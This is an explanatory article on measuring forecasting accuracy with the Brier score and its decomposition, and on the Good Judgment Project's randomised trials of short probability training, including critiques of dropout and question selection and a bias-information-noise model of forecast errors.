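# Does training in probability improve human forecasting and people's use of AI forecasts?

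## How forecasting accuracy is measured

Probability forecasting means estimating how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 100 percent. Weather services do it for rain, bookmakers for football matches and intelligence analysts, more reluctantly, for coups and missile tests. Psychologists have tried for decades to teach people to do it better. Many of their lessons take between two minutes and an hour, and advise people to find out how often similar events have happened, commit to a number and be less sure of themselves. AI systems now make forecasts too, so forecasters may also have to decide when to follow an AI's number and when to overrule it. The evidence on whether teaching helps with either task usually consists of small differences in a score, which are hard to interpret without knowing how the score works.

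### Questions that can be scored

Most predictions in public life are too vague to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock co-led the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015 and ran the main trials of forecaster training. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) reported that people take "could" or "might" to mean anything from about 10 to about 85 percent. A columnist who writes that a policy could provoke a backlash cannot be proved wrong, whatever happens. To be scored, a forecast needs an explicit probability, a defined outcome and a deadline.

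The tournament's organisers asked forecasters, for example, whether there would be a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012 (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). They defined "significant" as at least 20 infected people and five casualties, opened the question on 21 February and set it to close on 30 December. A question resolves when the event happens or the deadline passes, and everyone can then agree on the answer.

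A forecaster with no special knowledge of bird flu could begin by finding the proportion of recent years in China that had an outbreak of that size. This proportion is a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. Those past cases form the reference class. Choosing a different reference class, such as all of East Asia or only years with an early first case, may give a different base rate.

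The outcome of a single question can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent. A few days before the 2016 US presidential election, a reader of a philosophy website asked whether a Clinton victory would refute someone who had given Trump a 99 percent chance. Stairs (2016) replied that it would not, because "very probably not" does not entail "not". A surprising outcome is still evidence against the forecaster, and it is stronger evidence the more confident the forecast was, but this evidence accumulates over many questions.

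### The Brier score and its two scales

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy, the Brier score, comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to "play the system" by stating probabilities they didn't believe. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, so lower is better. Two versions are in use, and mistaking one for the other doubles or halves every score.

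For a yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The simpler version is

(p − y)²

which runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" included:

(p − y)² + [(1 − p) − (1 − y)]²

Since (1 − p) − (1 − y) equals −(p − y), the two squares are equal and add up to 2(p − y)². The original scale therefore runs from 0 to 2, and doubling a score on the 0-to-1 scale converts it to the original one. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 90 percent forecast, which scores 0.02 on the original scale if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. The same forecast scores 0.01 or 0.81 on the 0-to-1 scale. The original version can also be used for questions with three or more possible answers,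 which the tournament included.

Someone who says 50 percent to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.5 on the 0-to-2 scale. In the tournament's first two years, spreading probability evenly over the answers to every question would have scored 0.53 on the 0-to-2 scale, slightly above 0.5 because some questions had more than two answers. The average participant whom Mellers and colleagues studied scored 0.30. According to the research group AI Impacts, a forecaster who always claims 80 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.32 on the same scale. One who always claims 93 percent confidence and is right 93 percent of the time scores about 0.13, close to the best individuals in the tournament.

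Brier's hope that honesty would pay is a matter of algebra. Suppose the true probability of an event is t and the forecaster states p. On the 0-to-1 scale the expected score is

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = (p − t)² + t(1 − t)

The forecaster controls only the (p − t)² term, which is smallest when the forecast p equals the true probability t. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". As MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score on average, so even a real improvement in judgment changes the score very little.

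### Calibration, resolution and a worked example

Two forecasters can earn the same Brier score for quite different reasons. One may know a lot and exaggerate it, while the other knows less and reports it faithfully. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates these cases:

score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that will happen from those that will not. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is largest when half the events happen.

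A hypothetical forecaster answers 30 questions on the 0-to-1 scale, giving each event a probability of either 80 percent or 20 percent. Nine of the 30 events happen, so the base rate for the set is 0.30.

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Squared gap, forecast to frequency | Squared gap, frequency to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 |
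| 20% | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |

Each row counts in proportion to its number of questions, one third and two thirds.

- Calibration error: ⅓ × 0.0400 + ⅔ × 0.0025 = 0.015
- Resolution: ⅓ × 0.0900 + ⅔ × 0.0225 = 0.045
- Uncertainty: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21
- Score: 0.015 − 0.045 + 0.21 = 0.18

Scoring the 30 forecasts one at a time gives the same 0.18 (0.36 on the 0-to-2 scale). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) explains in full why the results match. In a group of questions that share the forecast p, where the event happens for a fraction q of them, the average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term, (p − q)², is the group's calibration error. Averaged over the groups, the second term, q(1 − q), equals uncertainty minus resolution.

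Uncertainty is also the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and he calculated that a constant forecast of 30 percent would score 0.42 on his scale, which doubles the 0.21 above. The forecaster in the table beats that benchmark by 0.03.

This forecaster could improve their score without learning anything about the world. If a colleague replaced every 80 percent with 60 percent and every 20 percent with 15 percent, calibration error would fall to zero, resolution would stay the same, and the score would drop from 0.18 to 0.165, an improvement of about 8 percent. This is recalibration, adjusting stated probabilities by a rule fitted to the forecaster's past record. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* treats the calibration term as the difference in score between the original forecasts and the recalibrated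 ones. Zhu and Ebert, writing on weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. In this example, changing the probability given to each group does not tell the forecaster which of the "80 percent" events were the four that failed. An 8 percent improvement after a training course might therefore mean that the trainees understand the world better, or only that they now give less extreme probabilities.

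The 8 percent also overstates what recalibration can achieve, because the colleague chose the corrections after seeing the outcomes. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* describes this bias. Ten questions is also a very small sample. Even if a forecaster's 80 percent forecasts were perfectly calibrated, six or fewer of ten such events would happen about 12 percent of the time.

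Overconfidence is a calibration error in which a forecaster gives probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent than the outcomes justify. The forecaster in the table was overconfident only in the 80 percent forecasts. The 20 percent forecasts were not extreme enough, since only 15 percent of those events happened. Both sets of forecasts were too high. The average forecast was 40 percent against a base rate of 30 percent, so much of the error comes from a general tendency to overestimate the chance that events will happen. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe a separate measure of this tendency, the squared difference between the average forecast and the base rate. Here it is 0.01, two thirds of the total calibration error.

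Researchers also measure overconfidence more directly, by subtracting accuracy from confidence. Every forecast in the table gives one side an 80 percent chance. The favoured side won 23 times out of 30, or 77 percent, so the forecasts were overconfident by about 3 points. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found the same level of overconfidence, 3 percent, across three years of real tournament forecasts.

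The decomposition suits a forecaster who answers the same question every day, such as whether it will rain. It is less suited to tournaments, where questions range over elections, epidemics and share prices, and whether "yes" means change or no change depends on arbitrary wording. Suppose the organisers had phrased the 20 low-probability questions the other way round, so that the forecaster said 80 percent to all 30 and 23 happened. The forecasts would carry the same information and the score would still be 0.18, but calibration error would now be 0.001, resolution zero and uncertainty 0.179. Merkle and Hartman address this by averaging the components over many possible ways of labelling the answers. Because the labelling doesn't affect the total score, claims about which component improved deserve more caution than claims about the total.

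### Comparing people who answer different questions

Tournament participants usually choose which questions to answer, so their raw scores can't be compared fairly. A forecaster with no skill who always states the base rate scores 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale where it rains on one day in ten, but 0.25 where it rains on half of all days. MacKay concludes that scores can't be compared fairly across sets of events with different frequencies.

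The Good Judgment Project standardised scores within each question. It subtracted the average score of everyone who answered the question from each person's score, then divided the result by the standard deviation of those scores, a measure of their spread. Lower scores are better, so a result of −0.5 means the person did half a standard deviation better than the average on that question. Choosing only easy questions gives no advantage, because everyone else does well on them too. However, standardised scores only compare participants with one another and don't show how accurate any of them are.

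Studies of training report its effect in two ways. A percentage gain compares average raw scores. If untrained forecasters average 0.40 and trained ones 0.36, the gain is 10 percent on either Brier scale. The percentage depends on how hard the questions were. The same difference of 0.04 would be a 40 percent gain on an easy set where untrained forecasters averaged 0.10. An effect in standard deviations compares the difference with how much individual forecasters' averages vary. If those averages have a standard deviation of 0.08, a difference of 0.04 is half a standard deviation, and the average trained forecaster beats roughly 69 percent of the untrained. If the standard deviation is 0.16, the average trained forecaster beats only about 60 percent.

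The size of a gap measured in standard deviations also depends on which standard deviation a study uses. Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions and followed them for the rest of the two years. The groups stayed 0.54 apart in standardised score, which they describe as more than half a standard deviation. That standard deviation measures the spread of scores on a single question, where luck has a large effect. Averaging over many questions removes much of the luck, and the forecasters' averages had a standard deviation of only 0.29. Measured against that spread, the same gap is nearly two standard deviations.

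### What a fair test of training needs

To measure the effect of training, researchers can randomly assign people to receive it or not, then have both groups forecast the same questions over the same months. Comparing forecasters before and after a course does not isolate that effect, because the later questions may be easier. Comparing people who chose the course with people who did not is little better, because volunteers are probably keener and more numerate to begin with.

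Comparing a course with no training shows whether it improves accuracy, but the course might also work by making people feel watched or take the task more seriously. Comparing it with different training of similar length helps separate the effect of the content from these other effects. In the tournament's first year, Mellers and colleagues used both comparisons, with one group that received no training and another that learned to build scenarios.

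The test questions should be about real events and resolve after the forecasts are made. General-knowledge quizzes are quick and can measure calibration, but skill at judging one's own memory may not carry over to forecasting next year's elections. It also helps if someone other than the trainers writes the questions, since trainers might favour the kind their course prepares people for. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that sponsored the tournament, selected the questions used there.

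A test needs many questions because the effect of luck on scores shrinks slowly as questions are added. MacKay compares two imaginary forecasters on events with probabilities near 50 percent. One knows every true probability, and the other is always 10 percentage points off. The worse forecaster has a 16 percent chance of scoring better over 100 questions and a 2 percent chance over 400. For two real forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 10 points, MacKay would want a score gap of more than 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale over 100 questions before ruling out luck.

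Recruiting more people solves only part of this, because everyone in a trial is scored on the same outcomes. If a course mainly teaches people to expect less change, its graduates will score well in a quiet year and badly in a turbulent one, however many of them there are.

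## The Good Judgment Project's trials of one-hour training

In each of the tournament's four years, the Good Judgment Project ran a test that meets most of these conditions. Five university research groups competed to give IARPA the most accurate daily probabilities, and each could choose how to recruit and train forecasters and combine their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project also used its entry to run experiments, and randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not.

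### The tournament and its volunteers

Each season lasted between eight and eleven months and offered 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could change their probabilities as often as they liked. Each forecast stood until the forecaster replaced it. A forecaster's score on a question was the average of their daily Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for the days when they had a forecast in place. Those who answered enough questions were paid $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy, and forecasters competed on leader boards.

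The project found its volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. In the first two years, volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests before they could start. Mellers and colleagues report that 83 percent were men, 76 percent were US citizens and 64 percent had some postgraduate training. The average age was 36.

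In year 1 the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups of about 177. Each group combined one of three training conditions (none, scenario training or probability training) with one of three ways of working. Some people forecast alone, some worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed, and some worked in online teams of up to 25. Another 653 volunteers traded in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. The comparisons below exclude these traders.

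### What the course taught

The year 1 modules took about 45 minutes, and later versions were meant to take no more than an hour. Forecasters worked through them at the start of the season, answered questions to check their understanding, and could reopen them at any time.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the training's content changed. The first probability module used the acronym CHAMP, for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases, and explained the difference between calibration and resolution. The scenario module used the acronym QUEST and taught people to question their views, imagine plausible best and worst cases, explore their assumptions, consider several of them and take heed of biases. This module closely resembled the training that intelligence analysts already received.

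In year 2 the project merged the two modules and added graphics and more quizzes. In year 3 it rewrote three of the CHAMP principles, added a sixth under the letter S, and added four from political science under the letters KNOW. It kept this ten-principle syllabus, CHAMPS KNOW, almost unchanged in year 4.

- C is for comparison classes, the course's name for reference classes. Chang and colleagues illustrate it with the 2002 US intelligence estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13 percent of the world's countries (26 of 194) had such weapons, and about 17 percent of those in the Middle East (3 of 18). Analysts who began there would have needed strong evidence to reach near-certainty. The choice of class matters, though, since a class made up of states that had used chemical weapons before, as Iraq had, would have given a higher figure.
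- H is for hunting for the right information. For the Russian missile question, the dates of earlier tests and official warnings to aircraft are more useful than a columnist's sense of the mood in Moscow.
- A is for adjusting and updating. If an event has a 20 percent chance of happening in the next four months and the risk is constant, the chance is only about 5 percent when three of those months have passed quietly. A forecaster who leaves the 20 percent standing loses accuracy through inattention.
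- M is for mathematical and statistical models. Someone asked whether Brent crude oil will pass a certain price within 30 days can count how often it has moved that far in 30 days before.
- P is for post-mortem analysis. A forecaster who gave 5 percent to something that happened should work out whether they overlooked evidence or simply met the one case in twenty.
- S is for selecting the right questions. A person who follows Zimbabwean politics should answer the question about its leadership and perhaps skip the one about Spanish bonds. In year 4 the project changed this to choosing the right level of effort for each question.
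- K is for knowing the power players and their preferences. On whether anyone will impose a no-fly zone over Syria, a forecaster can list the governments able to enforce or obstruct one and ask what each of them wants.
- N is for the norms and protocols of institutions. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would cease to be Italy's prime minister before 2012, and the rules for confidence votes limit how that can happen and how fast.
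- O is for other perspectives. The risk of a clash between Chinese and Japanese ships may look different to someone who reasons from Beijing's position and then from Tokyo's.
- W is for wildcards, the accidents that no trend foretells. A forecaster who sees no path to an event should still leave it a few percent.

The full CHAMPS KNOW course existed only in years 3 and 4, although the paper's abstract credits it with the gains of all four years.

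### Four years of results

Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained people who worked alone and forecast on more than 30 questions in the year. The last column of the table shows the difference in standardised scores (lower is better) divided by the spread of individual forecasters' averages.

| Year | Training | People | Mean Brier score (0 to 2) | Mean standardised score (standard deviation) | Reported gain | Gap in standard deviations |
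|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 152 | 0.42 | 0.07 (0.28) | | |
| 1 | Probability | 119 | 0.38 | −0.05 (0.24) | 10% | 0.46 |
| 1 | Scenario | 113 | 0.38 | −0.06 (0.23) | 11% | 0.50 |
| 2 | None | 194 | 0.39 | 0.05 (0.25) | | |
| 2 | Combined | 205 | 0.34 | −0.10 (0.25) | 12% | 0.60 |
| 3 | None | 116 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.28) | | |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 97 | 0.32 | −0.09 (0.27) | 6% | 0.33 |
| 4 | None | 131 | 0.38 | −0.01 (0.26) | | |
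| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW | 102 | 0.35 | −0.08 (0.24) | 7% | 0.28 |

A gap of 0.6 means the average trained forecaster beat about 73 percent of untrained forecasters, and a gap of 0.3 means about 62 percent. These effects are respectable for 45 minutes of instruction but small in absolute terms. On yes-or-no questions, a score of 0.42 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 46 percentage points, and a score of 0.38 to about 44.

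The trained group was ahead in every year, and each difference was statistically significant, though the evidence was weaker in years 3 and 4 (p = 0.021 and 0.028). The repeated result is more persuasive than any single p-value because each year brought new questions. Following the training's advice can still produce poor forecasts on a particular question. On 1 September 2011 the tournament asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The project's best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Such questions were not common enough in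 any of the four years to reverse the overall result.

Chang and colleagues also found that the benefit lasted. Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones at both the beginning and the end of every season. They could reread the 45-minute lesson whenever they liked, so this doesn't show that they remembered it for nine months.

The effect of training fell by roughly half after year 2, for reasons that are unclear. The principles added to the course did not visibly help. In year 3 the project also took in forecasters from rival teams and people who had heard of it through the press, and some of the new "untrained" forecasters may already have known the main ideas. The questions were also different.

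Two errors in the paper can mislead anyone who quotes it. The abstract gives the gains as 6 to 11 percent, and *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) repeats that range. However, the text and the table both give 12 percent for year 2, so the range should be 6 to 12 percent. For year 4, the text gives the trained group a mean of −0.01 and the controls a better mean of −0.08, which would make the training harmful. The table has the two means the other way round. The raw scores agree with the table, and so does a separate breakdown of that year's new recruits, in which the trained scored 0.36 and the untrained 0.39. The labels in the text are almost certainly swapped.

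### How much the probability content explains

In year 1, scenario training produced a gain of 11 percent and probability training a gain of 10 percent, and Chang and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Perhaps any thoughtful 45-minute module would have produced a similar gain.

The comparison was too small to settle this. With groups of 119 and 113, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 standard deviations or more, and the difference between two sensible courses is likely to be smaller. Mellers and colleagues had a much larger sample for the same year, with more than 500 people receiving each kind of training, because they included people who worked in teams or could see other people's forecasts. In that sample, probability training beat scenario training (p = 0.026), and scenario training beat no training (p < 0.001). Their test statistics imply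 a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations between the two courses and about 0.20 between scenario training and no training. On these figures, most of the benefit came with either course, and probability training added a smaller gain.

The extra benefit of probability training over scenario training was smallest among people working alone, the group Chang and colleagues studied. Mellers and colleagues give average scores for forecasts made in the first week, the middle two weeks and the last week of a question's life. Among people working alone, those with probability training scored better than those with scenario training by 0.01, 0.04 and 0. Among people who could see the crowd's forecasts, the differences were 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The benefit may have been larger for this second group because the probability module taught people to average several estimates and they had more estimates to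 average, but this is a guess, and the pattern could be due to chance.

Scenario training was not a placebo either, because it taught that the probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 100 percent, asked for a 95 percent range of possible outcomes and warned against predicting too much change. A control course on a subject like the history of the United Nations would have shown how much of the gain comes from spending 45 minutes on anything relevant, but the project never ran one, and after year 1 it compared training only with no training. In year 4, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and explaining their forecasts, and untrained ones 4.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that the course didn't merely make people work harder.

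### Who dropped out and who came back

If people drop out of a trial for reasons connected with the training, the remaining groups may differ in more than their training, despite random assignment. Mellers and colleagues report attrition of 7 percent in year 1 and 3 percent in year 2, but do not give separate figures for each group.

Chang and colleagues lost more people than that because they excluded everyone who forecast on 30 questions or fewer. They reasoned that these people had probably not taken the task seriously, and the project neither paid them nor invited them back. If the three groups who worked alone in year 1 were of average size, they had about 530 people in total, but the analysis covers 384. The loss also looks uneven, with 152 people remaining in the control group, compared with 119 and 113 in the trained groups. If each group began with 177 people, the rule removed about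 14 percent of the controls and about a third of the trained people. Mellers and colleagues independently found that trained people attempted fewer questions that year.

This could make the training look more effective than it was. Suppose the course discouraged some less motivated volunteers, who then answered only 20 questions and were left out of the analysis, while similar volunteers in the control group answered 31 and were kept in. The trained group would look better even if the course had taught its members nothing.

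This is unlikely to be the full explanation. There were 33 more controls than probability-trained forecasters. For those 33 to account for the whole gap, their average standardised score would have to be about 0.50, one and a half standard deviations worse than the control group's average. Mellers and colleagues also avoid most of the problem. Their test statistics imply that they kept nearly all of the 1,593 people assigned in year 1, and training still improved accuracy. In year 2, when the gap was largest, the more-than-30 rule seems to have removed only about a tenth of the people working alone, and the remaining trained group was slightly larger than the control group. For years 3 and 4, Chang and colleagues report only the people they analysed, so readers can't make the same check from the paper.

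The four years of favourable results are not four independent trials, because many forecasters returned from one year to the next and generally stayed in the same condition. In year 2, three quarters of the sample (301 of 399) were returning forecasters. That year the project also randomly assigned people who had taken scenario training to either probability training or no training. The "untrained" group therefore included some people who had been trained, which would make the measured effect smaller.

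New recruits provide a cleaner comparison, because each had just entered the experiment.

| Year | Untrained new recruits | Trained new recruits | Mean Brier scores, untrained and trained (0 to 2) | Gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 52 | 0.39, 0.35 | 10% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 60 | 44 | 0.33, 0.32 | 3% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 119 | 88 | 0.39, 0.36 | 7% | 0.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant by itself. Pooling them, with more weight on larger groups, gives a gap of about 0.07 in standardised score, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.12. The gap is slightly under 0.3 standard deviations of forecasters' average scores, about the same as the effect for everyone in years 3 and 4.

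The gap between trained and untrained forecasters was larger among veterans, at 13 percent in year 2 and 9 percent in year 3. Repeating the course may have helped the trained veterans, or those who chose to return may have been the ones it suited. Experience without training had no measurable benefit. Untrained veterans scored the same as untrained newcomers in year 2 and 9 percent worse in year 3.

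### The dispute over question choice and timing

Participants' freedom to choose their questions is a more serious objection to the trials than dropout. Forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. In year 1, the average score of untrained people working alone improved from 0.44 for forecasts made in a question's first week to 0.31 for those made in its last week, a difference about three times as large as the effect of training. Since a person's score covers only the days on which they have an active forecast, someone who joins a question late isn't scored on the hardest days. Standardising scores within a question doesn't remove this advantage.

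*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the first two years of the trials with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's underlying ability while allowing for differences between test items. The best-fitting models controlled for other factors, mainly which questions people chose and when they answered. These controls substantially reduced or eliminated the effects of training and teamwork on ability, and in some cases reversed them.

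Mellers replied in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that accurate forecasters need to be skilled at choosing questions and timing forecasts. On this view, a model that removes the effects of these skills removes part of what the course teaches. In year 3, the course explicitly taught one of them, under the letter S.

In their original analysis, Mellers and colleagues partly accounted for timing by adjusting for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question. Probability training still predicted better scores in both years. The researchers did not make an equivalent adjustment for which questions people chose to answer, and even on standardised scores, someone who answers only questions they know unusually well will look better than average.

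Both sides may be right about different uses of training. Someone who forecasts as a hobby, or for a firm that lets its staff specialise, benefits from choosing questions well. An analyst who is assigned a question and a deadline can't choose, so the tournament's figures may be too high for that analyst. Mellers has proposed a joint trial with the critics, in which everyone would answer every question within the same period and the organisers would again assign training and teamwork at random. No results seem to have appeared.

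### Training beside teams, talent and aggregation

Even if its measured effect is taken at face value, training was one of the smaller contributors to the project's victory. The scores below, again on the 0-to-2 scale, are for year 2 forecasts made during the middle two weeks of the time a question was open. Mellers and colleagues included only questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | Mean Brier score | Better than untrained individuals by |
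|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.39 | |
| Trained individuals | 0.36 | 8% |
| Untrained teams | 0.32 | 18% |
| Trained teams | 0.28 | 28% |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 | 51% |

Working in a team helped more than twice as much as training did. Team members shared news articles, explained their reasoning and encouraged one another. Those who commented more tended to be more accurate. Team members also received extra instruction in criticising each other constructively, so the team effect includes any effect of that instruction.

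Across the year 2 season, training helped people who worked alone significantly more than it helped teams. In the first week of that year's questions, trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones (0.40 against 0.38), and in the last week both scored 0.16. A forecaster with a dozen colleagues may get some of what the module teaches from them, such as a second estimate or a reminder that coups are rare.

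The superforecasters were the 60 best performers of year 1, whom the project put into five elite teams of 12. Their 51 percent is not a treatment effect, because the project selected them for their performance. They also made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams. If luck had put them at the top, they would have fallen back towards the average in their second year, but they did not.

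In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) estimate that recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets each contributed about 10 percent. Better methods of combining forecasts contributed a further 35 percent. The most important of these methods gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50 percent, so that 70 percent might become 90 percent. The average is moved because each forecaster has only part of the available information. If many people separately arrive at 70 percent from different evidence, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has.

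These percentages can't simply be added, because the 10 percent for training comes from comparing trained people with untrained ones, while the 35 percent comes from comparing a more sophisticated average of many forecasts with a plain one. A lone analyst has no set of forecasts to average, so can use only the training. An organisation with 200 forecasters can have a statistician apply a formula to forecasts it has already collected, at little cost, so a course is probably not the first thing it should buy.

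Selecting skilled forecasters has large benefits but requires substantial resources. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend that organisers with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2 percent. They cite evidence that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than how their forecasts are collected or combined. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) likewise found that the advantage of small, select crowds holds across different forecasting systems. These findings don't show how an individual can improve. Atanasov and Himmelstein state that the traits they link to skill are correlates, not causes, so copying the habits of good forecasters may not help.

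### Volunteers and people who choose to be trained

Everyone in these trials had volunteered to spend months forecasting foreign affairs for a token payment. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues note that participants were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general population. The demographics had hardly changed by years 3 and 4, when about 83 percent of the forecasters were male and 67 percent reported a graduate education.

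The course might help people outside the project more or less than it helped the project's forecasters. People who have never heard of base rates have more to learn, but they might also find the module harder or stop reading it. Among the project's forecasters, Chang and colleagues found that those with higher scores on tests of reasoning and numeracy gained slightly less from scenario training in year 1, but they found no such pattern in later years. These results are mildly encouraging for less able forecasters, although the sample was mostly graduates and included few people who struggle with percentages.

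Almost all the randomised evidence on training in geopolitical tournaments comes from this project, and the people who designed the course also analysed most of the results. IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, focused on combining human and machine forecasts. An independent team that repeated the training trial with assigned questions and a placebo course would add more than another analysis of the 2011 to 2015 data.

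Results from people who sign up for training are easier to find than results from randomised trials, but much harder to interpret. Good Judgment (2023), the company that grew out of the project, advertises a two-day workshop with figures from its public forecasting site. Participants' forecasts were 8 percent worse than the crowd's on that site before the workshop and 9 percent better afterwards. This improvement is larger than any in the randomised trials, and two days of teaching may well achieve more than 45 minutes.

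But these people chose to attend, presumably when they wanted to get better. They also began forecasting more intensively. The company counts 1,563 of their forecasts on 529 questions before the workshop and 6,989 on 724 questions afterwards, a rise from about three forecasts per question to nearly ten. More of the later forecasts may have been made shortly before a question closed, when everyone is more accurate, though the crowd would have shared some of that advantage. Some participants may have been beginners who would have improved anyway after a few months on the site. The figures also leave out anyone who took the workshop and then stopped forecasting. To find out how much of the change the teaching caused, the company could admit a random half of its applicants at once, put the rest on a waiting list, and score both halves on the same questions in the meantime.

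## Why the training works: less noise, base rates and more frequent updating

Trained forecasters scored better in the tournament trials. Later analyses of the same forecasts suggest that the course mainly made their forecasts less erratic, although its designers meant it to correct biases such as ignoring base rates.

### Separating bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains its model with a coin game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which has a base rate of 25 percent. The forecasters in the table differ in what they see and what they wrongly believe.

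| What the forecaster goes by | Forecasts | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fairness of the coin | Always 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| The first toss | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| The first toss, and a false belief that the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| An unrelated toss, mistaken for the first | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
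| The first toss, and an unrelated one mistaken for the second | 0% or 100% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Bias is the gap between the average forecast and the base rate. Information is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, a measure of how far they move together. Noise is the variance of the forecasts that remains after subtracting that covariance. In this game the score equals

0.1875 − information + noise + bias²

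where 0.1875 is the uncertainty term from Murphy's decomposition. The person who relies on an unrelated toss does worse than the person who knows nothing, because their forecasts vary for no good reason.

Noise damages resolution as well as calibration. When the last forecaster in the table says 100 percent, two heads come up half the time, and when they say 0 percent, two heads come up one time in six. Recalibrating those forecasts to 50 and 17 percent would improve the score from 0.25 to about 0.167. Ignoring the unrelated toss would improve it to 0.125. Training could therefore raise resolution without giving people new information, by teaching them to disregard irrelevant evidence.

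In a real tournament, researchers can't see what each forecaster is going by. Satopää and colleagues therefore imagine that every question has a hidden total, Z\*, of all the evidence for and against the event, including evidence that has not yet appeared. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster has an impression, Z, of this total, built from the signals they have noticed, some of them irrelevant. Z and Z\* follow normal distributions, and Z\* has a variance of 1. The three quantities are then

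- bias: μ = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- information: γ = covariance of Z and Z\*, from 0 (none) to 1 (omniscience)
- noise: δ = variance of Z − γ

and the forecaster states the probability

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts any number into a probability. Dividing by √(1 − γ) gives better-informed people more extreme forecasts, since less remains for them to learn. The researchers use this unbounded scale because bias and noise are hard to separate on the probability scale. The third forecaster in the table is perfectly consistent, yet the false belief about the coin produces 0.015 of apparent noise.

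The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew, they would correct for them, and nobody could detect either from the forecasts. It also assumes that everyone in a group has the same bias, information and noise, so it describes groups and not individuals.

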